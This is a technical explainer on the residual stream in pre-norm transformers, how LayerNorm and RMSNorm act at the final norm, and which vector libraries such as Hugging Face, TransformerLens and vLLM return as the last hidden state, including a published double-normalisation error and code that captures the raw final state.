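# Hidden states before the final norm: what the raw residual stream means and how to use it in interpretability

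## What is the residual stream, and where does the final norm act?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates that vector in many small steps. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its output by studying its internals, and much of this work starts by copying one of these vectors out of a running model.

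In most current models, the vector for a token is a running total, called the residual stream, to which each part of the model adds its output. Just before the model converts this total into word predictions, it rescales the vector in an operation called the final norm. The vectors before and after the final norm belong to the same token and have the same number of coordinates, but their values differ.

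### One token's path through the model

The model first looks up the current token's vector in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Some models add a second vector that marks the token's position. The result is h_0, the first value of the residual stream. Its number of coordinates, d, stays the same throughout the model. For example, d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, two of the seven models that Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) compared in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*.

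The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. A block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and the MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) works on each token's vector separately. If h is the stream as it enters a block, the block does this:

```
h'  = h  + Attention(Norm(h))
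h'' = h' + MLP(Norm(h'))
```

Norm is a normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard size. In the first line, the model makes a normalised copy of h, feeds it to the attention sublayer (along with the normalised copies for the other tokens it can attend to), and adds the output to h. In the second line, it does the same with the MLP. The result, h'', becomes h in the next block. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write the same equations in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models they study.

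After the last block, number L, one line remains:

```
logits = W_U · FinalNorm(h_L)
```

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's score, called its logit, the model multiplies that token's row by the normalised vector, coordinate by coordinate, and sums the products. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

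Each block only adds to the residual stream, so h_L is the sum of the embedding, one output from every attention sublayer, and one from every MLP. In Llama-3-8B, that is 65 vectors. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) explains that this accumulation usually gives the last block's output a high variance, so the model normalises it before the output step. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) similarly describes the final norm as a way to control the magnitude of the final outputs.

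Models built this way are called pre-norm transformers because the norm comes before each sublayer. The original transformer was a post-norm model, which normalised the sum after every addition. Some recent designs normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists as Peri-LN. Pre-norm spread because it made training easier. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained pre-norm models without the slow warm-up phase that post-norm models needed, and reached comparable results in less time. Their step-by-step comparison also shows that only the pre-norm model needs a final norm, because its last block ends with an addition, whereas a post-norm model's last block ends with a normalisation.

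### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalisations are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced the older one in *Layer Normalization*. In the form that transformers use, LayerNorm takes a vector x with coordinates x_1 to x_d and computes

```
LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i · (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b_i
```

Here μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates and σ² is their variance, the average squared distance from that mean. The model learns the gain vector g, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and the bias vector b, which adds an offset to each. The constant ε keeps the denominator above zero when all coordinates are equal.

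Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed a shorter version in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They suspected that LayerNorm owed its success to the division and that the subtraction of the mean was dispensable, so they left the subtraction out:

```
RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)
```

RMSNorm is named for its denominator, the root mean square of the coordinates. In current models, it has a gain but no bias. In Zhang and Sennrich's tests, it performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. According to Csordás and colleagues, RMSNorm has now usually replaced LayerNorm.

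Both operations discard the length of their input vector. For example, RMSNorm with every gain equal to 1 and ε left out maps (3, 4, 0, 0) to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), because it divides each coordinate by the root mean square, √(25/4) = 2.5. Doubling the input to (6, 8, 0, 0) doubles the root mean square to 5, so the output is the same. Any positive factor cancels in this way because it multiplies both the coordinates and the denominator. The original input therefore cannot be recovered from the output alone.

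LayerNorm also maps both of these vectors to the same output, roughly (0.70, 1.26, −0.98, −0.98), and its output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every coordinate. For example, adding 10 to each coordinate of the first vector gives (13, 14, 10, 10). This raises the mean by 10, but LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the output stays the same. RMSNorm would return a quite different output for the shifted vector, about (1.09, 1.18, 0.84, 0.84).

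Gupta and colleagues describe the same arithmetic as geometry. Before applying gain and bias, LayerNorm removes the part of x that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and rescales the rest to length √d. RMSNorm omits the removal and rescales x itself to length √d, which is 64 in Llama-3-8B. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through their seven models and found that the norms cut the spread in vector length between tokens by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model, and that gain and bias changed the lengths only marginally.

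The cancellation is exact only without ε. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, ε defaults to 0.00001 in its *LayerNorm* and to a far smaller value in its *RMSNorm*, where it depends on the number format. Neither default makes a visible difference for a vector of ordinary size, but ε can matter for a very short one. With ε at 0.00001, RMSNorm turns (0.003, 0.004, 0, 0) into about (0.74, 0.99, 0, 0), whereas without ε it would give (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0).

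Unlike the division, the gain can change a vector's direction as well as its length. For example, a gain of (1, 2, 1, 1) changes the normalised vector (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) to (1.2, 3.2, 0, 0), which points in a different direction. The gain is the same for every token in every text, but each norm computes the divisor separately for each token, from that token's vector alone.

### The stream itself stays unnormalised

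A pre-norm model normalises only the copy of the stream that enters each sublayer. In both block equations, the sublayer's output is then added to the unnormalised h.

As an invented example, suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0, 0) when it reaches an MLP, with gain 1 as before. The MLP receives the normalized copy, (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), and suppose it outputs (0, 0, 2, 1). The model adds that output to the original vector and gets (3, 4, 2, 1). If it had added the output to the normalized copy instead, the result would have been (1.2, 1.6, 2, 1), where the MLP's output is much larger relative to the existing part.

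If the stream had been (6, 8, 0, 0), the MLP would have received the same input and computed the same output, and the new state would be (6, 8, 2, 1), which is not a multiple of (3, 4, 2, 1). The next norm turns (3, 4, 2, 1) into about (1.10, 1.46, 0.73, 0.37) and (6, 8, 2, 1) into about (1.17, 1.56, 0.39, 0.20), so the same addition counts for roughly half as much in the longer stream. The length of the stream doesn't change what a sublayer computes, but it does determine how far a given addition can turn the total. In real models the stream tends to grow longer with depth, so an addition of a given size has less effect in later blocks.

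Adding the same amount to every coordinate of the residual stream does not change the output of a LayerNorm model. Every sublayer, and the unembedding too, receives the stream through a LayerNorm that removes the shift, and what later blocks add to the stream leaves the shift uniform across coordinates. Jiang and colleagues use this to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models. They subtract the mean from the embedding and from the output of every sublayer, replace each LayerNorm with an RMSNorm, and prove that the converted model computes the same function.

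### Where the residual-stream view comes from

Engineers had built networks with additive connections for years before anyone used those connections as the basis for interpreting language models. The usual reference for this approach is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and what a layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. Dar, Geva and colleagues build on this view in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). They credit the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist with introducing it in a 2020 text, and Elhage and colleagues with popularising it.

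Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They left normalisation out of their main analysis but covered it in an appendix. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain and adding the bias work the same way for every input, so one can merge these operations into the next weight matrix. The remaining step divides by a number that depends on the vector. They treat this number as a variable weight on everything that passes through that norm, and note that this makes contributions that run through different sets of layers hard to compare.

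LayerNorm as a model runs it changes a vector's direction as well as its magnitude, because the gain and mean subtraction both alter direction. Gupta and colleagues measured a substantial angle between the vectors before and after the norm in every layer. Dar and colleagues ignore LayerNorm because, they say, it changes only magnitudes, which is true of what remains of the norm after the merging that Elhage and colleagues describe. The purely additive picture is therefore exact for the stream itself but approximate wherever a component takes its input from the stream through a norm.

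### The points at which a vector can be read

The equations leave four kinds of vector that a researcher might copy out and call a hidden state.

| Name | Formula | Next use in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state after block l | h_l | The next block adds to it and makes normalised copies of it |
| Normalised input of a sublayer | Norm(h) or Norm(h') | One attention or MLP sublayer takes it as input |
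| Raw final state | h_L | The final norm takes it as input |
| Normalised final state | FinalNorm(h_L) | The unembedding turns it into logits |

The symbol h' denotes the raw state within a block, after attention and before the MLP. The raw final state is the raw state after the last block. It has its own name because software often returns the normalised final state instead.

The choice matters because a raw state is the sum of everything the model has added, with its original length intact. In the normalised final state, the final norm has changed the scale and the gain has reweighted the coordinates. Both states have d coordinates, so a method designed for one will usually run on the other without an error and return a wrong number.

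Papers number these states differently, which adds to the risk of a mix-up. Xiong and colleagues label a vector by the block it is about to enter and number the last block L, so the raw final state is x_{L+1}. Csordás and colleagues call it h_L, the notation used here. Jiang and colleagues write x_L, but they count every sublayer as a separate block. For a model with 32 attention sublayers and 32 MLPs, their L is therefore 64, and half of the states in their sequence are the halfway states between attention and MLP.

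## Which vector does the software return as the last hidden state?

Most researchers load models with a library, so their "last hidden state" is whatever the library returns under that name. A common choice is Hugging Face's transformers library. For Llama and Qwen2 models, the last entry in its list of hidden states is the normalised final state, and the list doesn't include the raw final state.

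### The tuple, entry by entry

With `output_hidden_states=True`, the library returns a tuple called `hidden_states`. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* defines it as one entry for the output of the embeddings plus one for the output of each layer. A model with L blocks therefore returns L + 1 entries, numbered from 0, and each entry holds one vector per token.

Read literally, this definition makes entry L the output of block L, which would be the raw final state. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked the source code of version 5.19.0 and found that in the Llama and Qwen2 code the last entry comes after the final norm. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, the tuple looks like this:

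| Entry | Vector | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | h_0 | Embedding |
| 1 | h_1 | Raw state after block 1 |
| 2 to 30 | h_2 to h_30 | Raw states after blocks 2 to 30 |
| 31 | h_31 | Raw state after block 31 |
| 32 | FinalNorm(h_32) | Normalised final state |

The last entry of the tuple, hidden_states[-1], is the normalised final state. The entry before it, hidden_states[-2], is raw but lacks the output of the last block.

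Treating all entries of the tuple alike gives the wrong result for the last block. Suppose a researcher subtracts each entry from the next to find what each block added. If the stream enters the last block as (3, 4, 0, 0) and the block adds (0, 0, 2, 1), the raw final state is (3, 4, 2, 1). With a gain of 1, the final norm turns this into about (1.10, 1.46, 0.73, 0.37). The subtraction then gives (−1.90, −2.54, 0.73, 0.37), which wrongly suggests that the last block erased most of what earlier blocks wrote.

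Tsatsos encountered the mixed tuple while training probes, simple classifiers that read a property of the text from a model's internal vectors, and testing whether they still worked on models derived from the original. It did little damage to that study because Tsatsos chose the best layer separately in eight splits of the data for each of four model families, and the last layer was best only once, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper numbers layers from 0, so its "layer 27" is entry 28 of the tuple. The runs did not fix a version of the library, so the code Tsatsos checked may differ from the code that produced the results.

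Indexing also works differently during text generation. The library's generate method returns one tuple for each generated token, so hidden_states[0] contains every layer for the first step, and hidden_states[0][-1] is the last layer of that step.

### How the library sets the last entry, and which models differ

This pattern goes back at least to version 3.1.0. A user of that version asked on Hugging Face's forum, in *Last layer hidden state*, whether the last of GPT-2's 13 entries comes from before or after its final LayerNorm. It comes from after. The code looped through the blocks and appended the current vector to the tuple before each one. After the loop, it applied the final norm and then appended the last entry.

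Newer versions collect the vectors with forward hooks, a change made in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* (Cyrilvallez, 2026). A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen part of the model runs, and it can copy that part's input or output. Hooks on the blocks would give the raw final state as the last vector. Tsatsos found a normalised vector there in a later version, so the library must replace the collected vector with the model's normalised output before returning the tuple. PaddleNLP, a similar library for the Paddle framework, also overwrites the last entry with the normalised state.

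The change to hooks also fixed an unrelated bug that could produce wrong vectors. Previously, the library temporarily replaced functions inside the model on every call, so two threads running the same model at once could interfere with each other. Cyrilvallez describes the outputs collected in that case as "fully random". The maintainers did not backport the fix to version 4, and even the new code is not thread-safe when the user compiles the model with PyTorch.

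In Llama and Qwen2, hidden_states[-1] matches last_hidden_state, a separate output that holds the model's final vectors, because both outputs hold the normalised final state. Hugging Face warns that the two may differ in other models, because some normalise or otherwise process the final vectors before returning them, but it does not list those models. Where the outputs differ, hidden_states[-1] is probably the raw vector and last_hidden_state the normalised one. The output type for plain next-word prediction has no last_hidden_state field, so users of such a model cannot compare the two directly.

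The last entry sometimes needs to be raw, as in some vision models. LLaVA-Next, which answers questions about images, uses image vectors from a separate encoder, taken before that encoder's last LayerNorm. Hugging Face's text-generation-inference server applied that norm when the encoder was SigLIP, until the commit *Fix: don't apply post layernorm in SiglipVisionTransformer* removed it as a bug.

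Models that come with their own code add further variants. In *All hidden states dont contain last hidden states*, the user zyccyz reported that the tuple from Qwen-7B, which predates Qwen2, seemed to lack its last entry. If the code appended a vector before each block and none after the loop, hidden_states[-1] would be the raw state after block L − 1. NVIDIA's *model output utils* notes that some custom models save memory by storing only the final vectors, in a single array. Indexing that array with −1 selects the last text in the batch instead of the last layer, without raising an error.

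### A published case of double normalisation

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied why language models answer factual questions incorrectly when a decoder can find the right answer in their internal states. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions from the PopQA dataset. For each question, they compared the logit of the correct answer's first token with that of the strongest competing token.

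In the first version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson's code applied the final norm and then the unembedding to the last entry of hidden_states. This is the usual way to decode an earlier entry, which is a raw state, into words, but the last entry had already passed through the final norm. The code therefore normalised it a second time, and every quantity they computed at the model's output came from a distorted vector.

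Ruscio and Thompson measure the damage in the corrected version. They rebuilt the logits for 50 questions per model, once with a single norm and once with two, and counted how often the highest-scoring token matched the one in the model's own output. They ran the same comparison on five Qwen3 models added in the revision.

| Model | Same top token, one norm | Same top token, two norms | Correlation with the model's own logits, two norms |
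|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 72% | 0.970 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96% | 78% | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 84% | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 96% | 88% | 0.988 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 16% | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 98% | 56% | 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 64% | 0.953 |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 84% | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 34% | not reported |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 12% | not reported |
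| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 2% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 26% | not reported |

The correlations would not have revealed the error. For Qwen2.5-3B, the doubly normalised logits correlate at 0.956 with the correct ones, yet their top token is wrong in 84 percent of cases. A correlation covers the whole vocabulary, and most tokens have no chance of ranking first, whereas the top token depends on small gaps between the few highest logits.

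Ruscio and Thompson withdrew one of the paper's conclusions when they revised it. In the first version, they raised the correct answer's score to the level typical of questions the model got right. They reported that this change almost never made Qwen2.5-3B choose the correct token, and they used such results to sort the models into two groups, one limited by weak support for the answer and the other by strong alternatives. In the corrected version, the change produced the correct first token in 90.7 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, within the range of 83.0 to 92.2 percent across all eight models. They replaced the grouping with a test for each question.

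They don't attribute the whole reversal to the extra norm. The revision also changed the prompts, the set of failures, and where in the model they edited the vector. The reconstruction figures show that the extra norm badly corrupted the measurements, most of all in Qwen2.5-3B, but they don't show how much of the old result it caused. Rerunning the first version with only the norm corrected would show this.

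### Why a second norm changes the ranking

A second pass through the norm changes the vector because it applies the gain again. A norm that only divided would have no effect the second time.

An RMSNorm with gain (2, 1, 1, 1) divides the raw final state (3, 4, 0, 0) by its root mean square, 2.5, which gives (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The gain then doubles the first coordinate, which gives (2.4, 1.6, 0, 0). Applying the norm again divides this vector by its root mean square, about 1.44, and doubles the first coordinate again, which gives about (3.33, 1.11, 0, 0).

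Now suppose that the unembedding scores token A by reading coordinate 1 and token B by reading 1.8 times coordinate 2.

| | Vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One norm | (2.4, 1.6, 0, 0) | 2.40 | 2.88 | B |
| Two norms | (3.33, 1.11, 0, 0) | 3.33 | 2.00 | A |

In general, if ε is left out, two passes of RMSNorm give

```
RMSNorm(RMSNorm(x))_i = g_i² · x_i / RMS(g_1·x_1, …, g_d·x_d)
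```

where RMS is the root mean square of the listed numbers. The divisor is the same for every coordinate, so the relative weight of coordinate i depends on the square of its gain. If all gains equal the same positive number c, the numerator contains c² and the divisor contains c, and the result is c · x_i / RMS(x), exactly what one pass gives. LayerNorm with a uniform gain and no bias is equally unaffected. With a bias, the second pass also subtracts a new mean, rescales the first bias, and adds the bias again.

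The harm thus depends on how uneven the gains are and on which coordinates separate the leading tokens. Uneven gains could plausibly explain why the Qwen models were harmed so much more than the Llama models, but this is a guess because Ruscio and Thompson do not report the gains.

Double normalisation can distort a result even when the top token stays the same. If token B's logit is 4 times coordinate 2 instead of 1.8 times, it comes to 6.4 after one norm and about 4.4 after two. B beats A both times, but its lead shrinks from 4.0 to about 1.1. If these were the only two tokens, B's probability would fall from 98 to 75 percent. Agreement on the top token is therefore a lenient standard for a study that measures gaps between logits, as Ruscio and Thompson's does.

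### How to get the raw final state and test it

The simplest way to obtain the raw final state is to copy the vector that enters the final norm. In PyTorch, a pre-hook does this by running just before the chosen part of the model. In the Llama and Qwen2 code, the final norm is model.model.norm and the unembedding is model.lm_head:

```python
saved = {}

def keep_input(module, args):
    saved["raw_final"] = args[0]

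handle = model.model.norm.register_forward_pre_hook(keep_input)
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
    handle.remove()
    rebuilt = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(saved["raw_final"]))

print((rebuilt - out.logits).abs().max())
print((rebuilt.argmax(-1) == out.logits.argmax(-1)).float().mean())
```

A hook on the output of the last block gives the same vector. In some versions of the library, a block returns its output inside a tuple, so the hook must take the first element.

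The last three lines of code test the saved copy by applying the final norm and the unembedding to it and comparing the result with the model's own logits. They compute the largest difference and the share of positions with the same top token. This is essentially the check that Ruscio and Thompson used, and it needs only a few dozen texts.

The same test shows whether the last entry of an unfamiliar model's tuple is normalised or raw. If `model.lm_head(out.hidden_states[-1])` reproduces the logits without another norm, the entry is the normalised final state. If the logits match only after the final norm is applied, the entry is raw. If the model processes its logits further, for example by multiplying them by a constant, the test needs to include that step.

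Even a correct reconstruction may not match perfectly. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Two tokens with slightly different scores can therefore receive the same logit, and a more precise reconstruction will separate them. In the Qwen3 models, Ruscio and Thompson found that the largest error in any logit was 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the model, and that whenever the reconstruction's top token differed from the model's, the model's own logits contained an exact tie. They did not record ties for the first eight models, so the cause of the few mismatches there is unknown.

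The reconstruction test also can't detect whether an earlier step has rescaled the raw final state, because the final norm discards length. To check the length, one can record the outputs of the last attention sublayer and the last MLP, add them to hidden_states[-2], and compare the sum with the saved vector.

### What other tools return

TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, gives each point in the residual stream its own name. It numbers blocks from 0, so the raw final state in a 32-block model is blocks.31.hook_resid_post. These vectors can still differ from Hugging Face's because the HookedTransformer class by default rewrites the weights when it loads a model. This preserves the model's output probabilities but changes some of the intermediate vectors.

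First, HookedTransformer folds each norm's gain and bias into the weights that come next, as Elhage and colleagues describe. In the example above, the final norm then outputs (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) instead of (2.4, 1.6, 0, 0), and the unembedding's weights for coordinate 1 are doubled, so token A still scores 2.40 and token B 2.88. The folding does not change the raw states, but a normalised state from TransformerLens lacks the gain that Hugging Face's includes.

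Second, in models with LayerNorm, HookedTransformer centres all weights that write to the stream, which removes the mean from every raw state, as in the conversion by Jiang and colleagues. For example, a raw state of (3, 4, 0, 0) becomes (1.25, 2.25, −1.75, −1.75). The model's output stays the same, but lengths and angles measured on the raw state change. HookedTransformer skips this step for models with RMSNorm, such as Llama, and the raw states of these models match Hugging Face's up to rounding.

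Third, the class centres the unembedding, which shifts all logits at a position by the same amount. This doesn't change the probabilities, but researchers need to remove the shift before comparing reconstructed logits with Hugging Face's. To get the original vectors, they can load the model with from_pretrained_no_processing, which skips all of these changes.

vLLM, a library for running models at high speed, splits the stream in two. According to the source code that vLLM publishes for Llama, each block returns a pair of vectors called hidden_states and residual. The first is only the output of the block's MLP. The second is the stream as it stood after attention. The library postpones the addition to the next norm, which adds the two parts and normalises the sum in one operation.

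In the notation of the block equations, vLLM returns MLP(Norm(h')) and h' separately, and the raw state is their sum. If the stream after attention is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the MLP outputs (0, 0, 2, 1), a hook that copies only the first part gets (0, 0, 2, 1) and misses everything added to the stream before the MLP. This mistake is easy to make because the first part is named hidden_states.

Users can avoid it with vLLM's own export function, which saves the states of the layers they list. The function uses the code for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one. According to vLLM's *extract hidden states*, the list can include the number of layers in the model, which selects the last layer's output without the final norm. An example command from vLLM requests layers 3, 18, 33 and 36 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 blocks. Here, entry 36 is the raw final state, whereas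 in Hugging Face's Llama and Qwen2 code the entry whose index equals the number of blocks is normalised. A researcher who collects vectors with one tool and analyses them with the other can therefore mix the two states even when the layer numbers match.

MAX, Modular's system for running models, lets the user choose. Its documentation lists the options ALL, which returns every token's hidden states, and ALL_NORMALIZED, which returns them after the model's final norm. ALL presumably returns raw vectors, since there is a separate option for normalized ones, but its description doesn't mention the norm. MAX also has an option called LAST, which refers to the last token of the text, not the last layer.

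## What does the raw final state hold, and what does the final norm discard?

The raw final state holds everything the model has written for a token, added together. If a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention sublayer and the MLP in block l, then

```
h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)
```

The final norm discards the length of this sum, and LayerNorm also discards its mean. Whether this loss matters to a researcher who reads the normalised vector depends on what sets the length and whether the model uses it.

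### Why the stream grows longer

Adding a vector f to the stream h changes its squared length as follows:

```
|h + f|² = |h|² + 2 h·f + |f|²
```

The dot product h·f is positive if f points partly along h, zero if the two are perpendicular, and negative if f points partly against h. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) estimates the growth by assuming that contributions are independent, so that their dot products average zero. The sum of L contributions of length 1 then has an expected squared length of L, so it is about √L long. If the contributions all pointed the same way, their sum would be L long.

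A longer stream is harder to turn: a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a stream of length 10 by only about 6 degrees. To turn the stream as much as an early sublayer does, a later one must write a vector about √L long. When Franke and colleagues trained a GPT model with half a billion parameters, the vectors entering its deeper blocks did grow longer. Because weight decay usually shrinks the weights a little at every training step, they suspect that the gains in each block's input norms produce the larger outputs.

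This table compares the estimate with published measurements. If the embedding and all 2L sublayer outputs had the same length, the stream would grow by a factor of √(2L + 1) in total. The last column gives the constant growth factor per block that would produce this total.

| Model | Blocks | Measured growth per block | Growth per block if contributions were independent and equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
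| GPT-2 small | 12 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | about 1.3 | 1.12 |

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports the first three measurements, which probably cover only part of each model. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it also reports a total growth of 4.4, which a rate of 1.33 would reach in about five blocks. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports the Llama figure, with the mean length rising from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at "layer 31". The model has only 16 blocks, so the numbering may count sublayers.

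The estimate is close for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B but far too low for the other two. In those models, later blocks must write longer vectors than earlier ones, or vectors that point partly along the stream, or both. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* describes the growth as exponential, as happens when each block's output keeps a fixed size relative to the stream. To lengthen the stream by a factor of 1.33, a block must add a vector 88 percent as long as the stream if the two are perpendicular, but only 33 percent as long if they point the same way.

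This growth does not appear harmful in itself. Franke and colleagues worry that it destabilises training, and some methods suppress it, but *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports better models from a method that increases it. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the stream had four times the variance of the stream in an ordinary pre-norm model, or about twice the length.

### How much each layer contributes

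Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each block's output relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks, on ten questions from a set of school mathematics problems. The ratio is

```
|a_l + m_l| / |stream entering the block|
```

The size of the sublayer outputs relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, then drops sharply near the middle, especially for the attention sublayers. It rises again only in the last few layers. The sublayer outputs grow with depth, but more slowly than the stream.

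The direction of the contributions also changes near the middle. For most of the first half, apart from an early stretch, blocks tend to add vectors that point partly against the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. In the second half, the added vectors tend to point along the stream, strengthening what is already there. The overall angle is a rough indicator, since a block can erase one thing and write another without changing it.

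Late layers can matter to the output even when their ratio is low. When Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, skipping a late layer affected next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early one, although it had almost no effect on predictions at later positions. Late layers can also contribute more than early layers to the raw final state despite a low ratio. If the stream is 5 units long early in the model and 100 units long late in the model, a late block with a ratio of 0.1 adds 10 units, twice the length of the early stream.

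The rise in the last few layers matters when `hidden_states[-2]` stands in for the raw final state, because that entry omits the last block's output, which in this model is one of the unusually large late contributions.

### Massive activations

At a few tokens, a handful of coordinates, called massive activations, can be far larger than all the others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition, which requires an absolute value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median for the layer. Massive activations usually occur at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation, and they barely change from one text to another. The tokens that carry them also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention from later tokens despite having little content. An attention head's weights must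 add up to one, so that weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

Massive activations can distort measurements of vector length. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium grows from about 500 to 3,600 units in layer 3, which is nearly ten times the typical length for other tokens. An average that includes the first token can therefore misrepresent the other tokens, especially in short texts.

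They also shrink the other coordinates when the vector is normalised. RMSNorm with gain 1 turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into about (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) but leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. The last three coordinates are the same in both raw vectors, but after the norm they are about 50 times smaller in the first vector than in the second.

Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed, so knowing them for one training run doesn't identify them in another. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed, and no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one run.

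### What can be recovered from the normalised final state

Under RMSNorm, the direction of the raw final state survives. If y is the normalised final state and no gain is zero, dividing each coordinate by its gain gives

```
y_i / g_i = x_i / RMS(x)
```

For example, dividing the normalised vector (2.4, 1.6, 0, 0) elementwise by a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) gives (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), which has the direction of the raw state but not its length. We can therefore compute the exact angle between two tokens' raw final states from the normalised ones, but not the distance between them.

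In principle, the normalized vector still depends slightly on the original length because of the small constant ε. If the root mean square of x is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the recovered vector has a root mean square of 0.999995 instead of 1. Most models run in 16-bit formats, which cannot represent a difference that small.

Under LayerNorm, subtracting the bias and then dividing by the gain gives the direction of the raw state with its mean removed. The mean and the length are both lost. Gupta and colleagues explain that training cannot bring them back because the gain and bias are the same for every token, whereas the mean and the divisor differ from token to token. In practice, losing the mean changes little. In all seven models they examined, including those with RMSNorm, the raw states were on average almost perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so they had hardly any mean to remove.

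LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so its output coordinates add up to zero once the bias is subtracted and the gain divided out. The sum of y_i / g_i, where y is the output and g is the gain, is therefore the same for every token. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) calls this a dead direction, computable from the gain alone, and shows that RMSNorm has no equivalent.

After RMSNorm, by contrast, the mean of (y_i / g_i)² is 1 for every token, up to rounding. A researcher with saved vectors of unknown origin can use these two facts to check whether the vectors have passed through the final norm. This requires the norm's weights but not rerunning the model.

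### Does the length carry information?

The final norm cancels the overall length of the raw final state, so the length doesn't affect the model's prediction. The length could still carry information that a researcher can read, or affect the computation at earlier layers.

McClendon and colleagues argue that a vector's length has little effect in the forward pass, which turns text into predictions, because every sublayer reads a normalised copy. They find that length matters mainly in the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust the weights during training, because the norm divides the gradient by the root mean square of the vector. When they removed the large coordinates of an attention sink one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. A long vector therefore reduces the gradient at a token that many later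 tokens attend to, where gradients would otherwise accumulate.

Before the last block, the length of the residual stream matters more than this suggests. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer has little direct access to the length of the stream it writes to. The layer learns an output size that suits a typical token, so its output changes the direction of an unusually long stream too little and that of an unusually short one too much.

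In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026) tested the effect of vector length directly in Pythia-410M. In layers 8 to 15 of 24, they either rotated each vector or changed its length, with both changes moving the vector the same distance. Before these changes, the vectors were 15 to 25 units long and the loss was 4.107. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

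| Distance moved | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

Direction mattered far more than length for small changes, and the gap narrowed for large ones. Length mattered more in a grammar test, in which Vardhan and Sai Teja checked how often the model preferred sentences such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". At a distance of 5, changing the length lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 percent, while changing the direction lowered it only to 87.9 percent.

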